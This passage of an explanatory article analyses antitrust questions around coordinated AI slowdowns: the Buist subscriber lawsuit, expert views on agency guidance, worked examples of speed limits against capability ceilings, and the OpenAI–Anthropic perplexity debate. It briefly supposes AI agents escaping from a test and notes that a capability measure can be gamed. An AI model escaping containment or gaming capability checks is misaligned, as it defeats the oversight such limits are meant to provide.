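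Public statements can show an agreement, but these are ambiguous. Altman said OpenAI could begin "the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption, right after welcoming consistent federal safety requirements, so he may have meant testing and auditing. The talks that Lehane confirmed concerned SAFA. Amodei's essay was partly an appeal to the government, and the immunity for lobbying may cover that part. The same-day responses are the plaintiffs' strongest evidence, though general approval of an idea is weaker than a promise to act by a certain date.

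The plaintiffs would also have to prove harm. They argue in their complaint that subscribers will get less for their money if AI improves more slowly than it would under competition. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Suppose competition would raise the value of a $20 monthly subscription by $2 every month, and a slowdown cuts that increase to $1. After a year, the subscriber is getting $12 a month less in value than under competition and has lost $78 in total. For 10 million subscribers, that is $780 million before a court triples the damages.

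The lawsuit came less than a week after the alleged agreement, too soon for anyone to measure a slowdown. A court would have to decide how good a model would have been if its developer had not held back. It would also have to distinguish an agreement between companies from one company's own decision to be careful, which is legal. If OpenAI alone decided to pause training because its agents had escaped from a test, subscribers might lose just as much and have no antitrust claim.

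The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even an antitrust exemption. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, argued that leaving safety to private agreements between powerful companies was itself dangerous. As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on any of this.

### Guidance instead of an exemption

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether developers that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most of the answers published in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One contributor pointed to a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications."

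Several experts suggested a business review letter. A company describes to the Justice Department what it plans to do, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue a similar advisory opinion. For example, developers could submit a plan to exchange reports of cyberattacks but not discuss release dates, and find out before they begin whether the government objects. The agencies could also revise such guidance more easily than Congress could repeal a law that turned out badly.

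The lawyer Evan Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But a letter states only the intentions of the agency that wrote it. Subscribers could still sue, as the plaintiffs in *Buist* did, so a letter may not be enough for a developer that fears triple damages. An exemption from Congress could rule out such suits. The companies would also be asking for an opinion from agencies whose leaders may already distrust them, including Ferguson's FTC.

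The survey does not show that most experts consider a joint slowdown legal. Someone who says existing law is good enough may believe that it permits a slowdown or that it rightly forbids one. One contributor thought that weighing safety against lost competition might conflict with the Supreme Court's ruling on the engineers' bidding ban. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, because the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to make it safe. The Chamber picked the contributors and did not publish a count of the answers, so the survey is better evidence of what specialists disagree about than of how many hold each view.

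### Who gains from a slowdown

A slowdown that binds only the leaders would help their competitors. Suppose the leading models score 100 on some measure of ability and a follower's model scores 70. Without limits, every developer gains 5 points a month, so the follower is six months behind. The table shows what each would score after a year.

| Limit | Leaders | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
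| None | 160 | 130 | 30 |
| Leaders alone go at half speed | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| Everyone goes at half speed | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| Everyone goes at half speed above 100 | 130 | 115 | 15 |
| Nobody may exceed 130 | 130 | 130 | 0 |

If only the leaders slow down, the follower draws level within a year. The slowdown then makes entry easier, much as a cartel's higher prices attract new firms. The follower might catch up more slowly if it learns from the leaders' research, since it would have less to learn from. If it gained only 4 points a month, it would reach 118 and still be 12 points behind.

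A speed limit for everyone preserves the leaders' advantage. The gap stays at 30 points, but closing it takes twelve months of work at half speed instead of six. A new company would be even worse off, because starting from zero it would need 40 months instead of 20 to reach 100, a score the leaders reached without a limit. Exempting models that score below 100 removes most of that burden, and the follower then closes half the gap.

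Under a ceiling of 130, the leaders reach it after six months and have to wait, while the follower keeps going and catches up six months later. A ceiling and a speed limit can therefore have opposite effects on competition, even if they slow the leaders equally over a year.

Leaders could still profit for a while from a slowdown that doesn't stop followers from catching up. Suppose two leaders each take in $10 billion a year and spend $6 billion of it on developing their next model, mainly to stop the other from winning their customers. If they agree to spend half as much, each saves $3 billion in the first year. If a follower then catches up and each leader's revenue drops to $6 billion, each leader's yearly profit falls to $3 billion, from $4 billion before the agreement. The first year's savings are gone by the end of the fourth year. Meanwhile, customers have had slower progress, so the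 agreement could harm them even though a competitor gained. Subscribers therefore have a clearer complaint than Cohere would have about an agreement that left Cohere free to race.

The second step of Amodei's September plan covered frontier developers throughout the democratic world, not only the leaders. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved from coordination among companies toward legislation. He proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic would meanwhile take some first steps voluntarily.

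A law would bind followers who refuse to join a private pact, at least within the United States. Asking for one would also carry less antitrust risk for the leading companies than making a pact among themselves. But a law could do more to protect the leaders from new competitors, because it would restrict companies that a private pact would leave free.

A limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves would mainly restrict the leaders at first, since they have the best systems. Later it might restrict entrants more, because a company with 20 researchers might hope to compete with one that employs 2,000 by giving most of the work to AI agents. A strict limit on automated research would favor the company with the larger staff. Lawmakers could reduce that effect by applying the limit only to the most capable models.

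Foreign competition also limits the protection the leaders could expect. If Chinese developers ignored an American speed limit, they would catch up as the follower does in the table, while American start-ups would remain behind the American leaders. Amodei's third step was meant to deal with countries outside the agreement, but he acknowledged that their compliance would be difficult to check.

### The limits OpenAI proposed

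On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), a commentary on Amodei's November essay, treats OpenAI as another company that now wants to pace development.

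These limits work more like a series of ceilings than a speed limit, so followers should be able to catch up whenever the leaders have to stop. Followers could lose that advantage when a developer has to seek permission to continue. Suppose it costs $200 million in research and testing to prove that safeguards are adequate. If one successful demonstration raises the limit for everybody, the leader pays and the followers benefit. If every developer has to make its own case, each follower must find $200 million from a smaller income, and the leaders may be far above the limit by the time it succeeds. Someone would also have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. If the leaders were the judges, they could decide when a competitor was allowed to release a better model.

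The plan needs a measure of ability that all the companies accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers its perplexity to 2. A limit would set the lowest perplexity a model could have without extra safeguards. It would be easy to check, much as the broadcasters' association could count commercials.

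Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A model could become much better at hacking, for instance, without becoming better at predicting ordinary text.

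If Kaplan is right, the limit would favor developers that are good at reinforcement learning, whether or not their models were safer. A start-up that was especially efficient at training models on text would reach the limit sooner, while a competitor with an equally capable model could stay below it by training differently. Kaplan works for one of the companies the measure would restrict, so he is not neutral, but anyone can test his claim by comparing models' perplexity with their performance on dangerous tasks.

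OpenAI's leaders publicly invited competitors to accept limits on their products, and Anthropic answered with data and an offer to collaborate. The plaintiffs in *Buist* could cite this exchange as another proposal and response. Anthropic could answer that Kaplan criticized the measure instead of accepting a limit, and that publishing the figures let customers and smaller developers see them too. That defense would be weaker if the companies privately agreed on a better measure and then stopped development at the same point.
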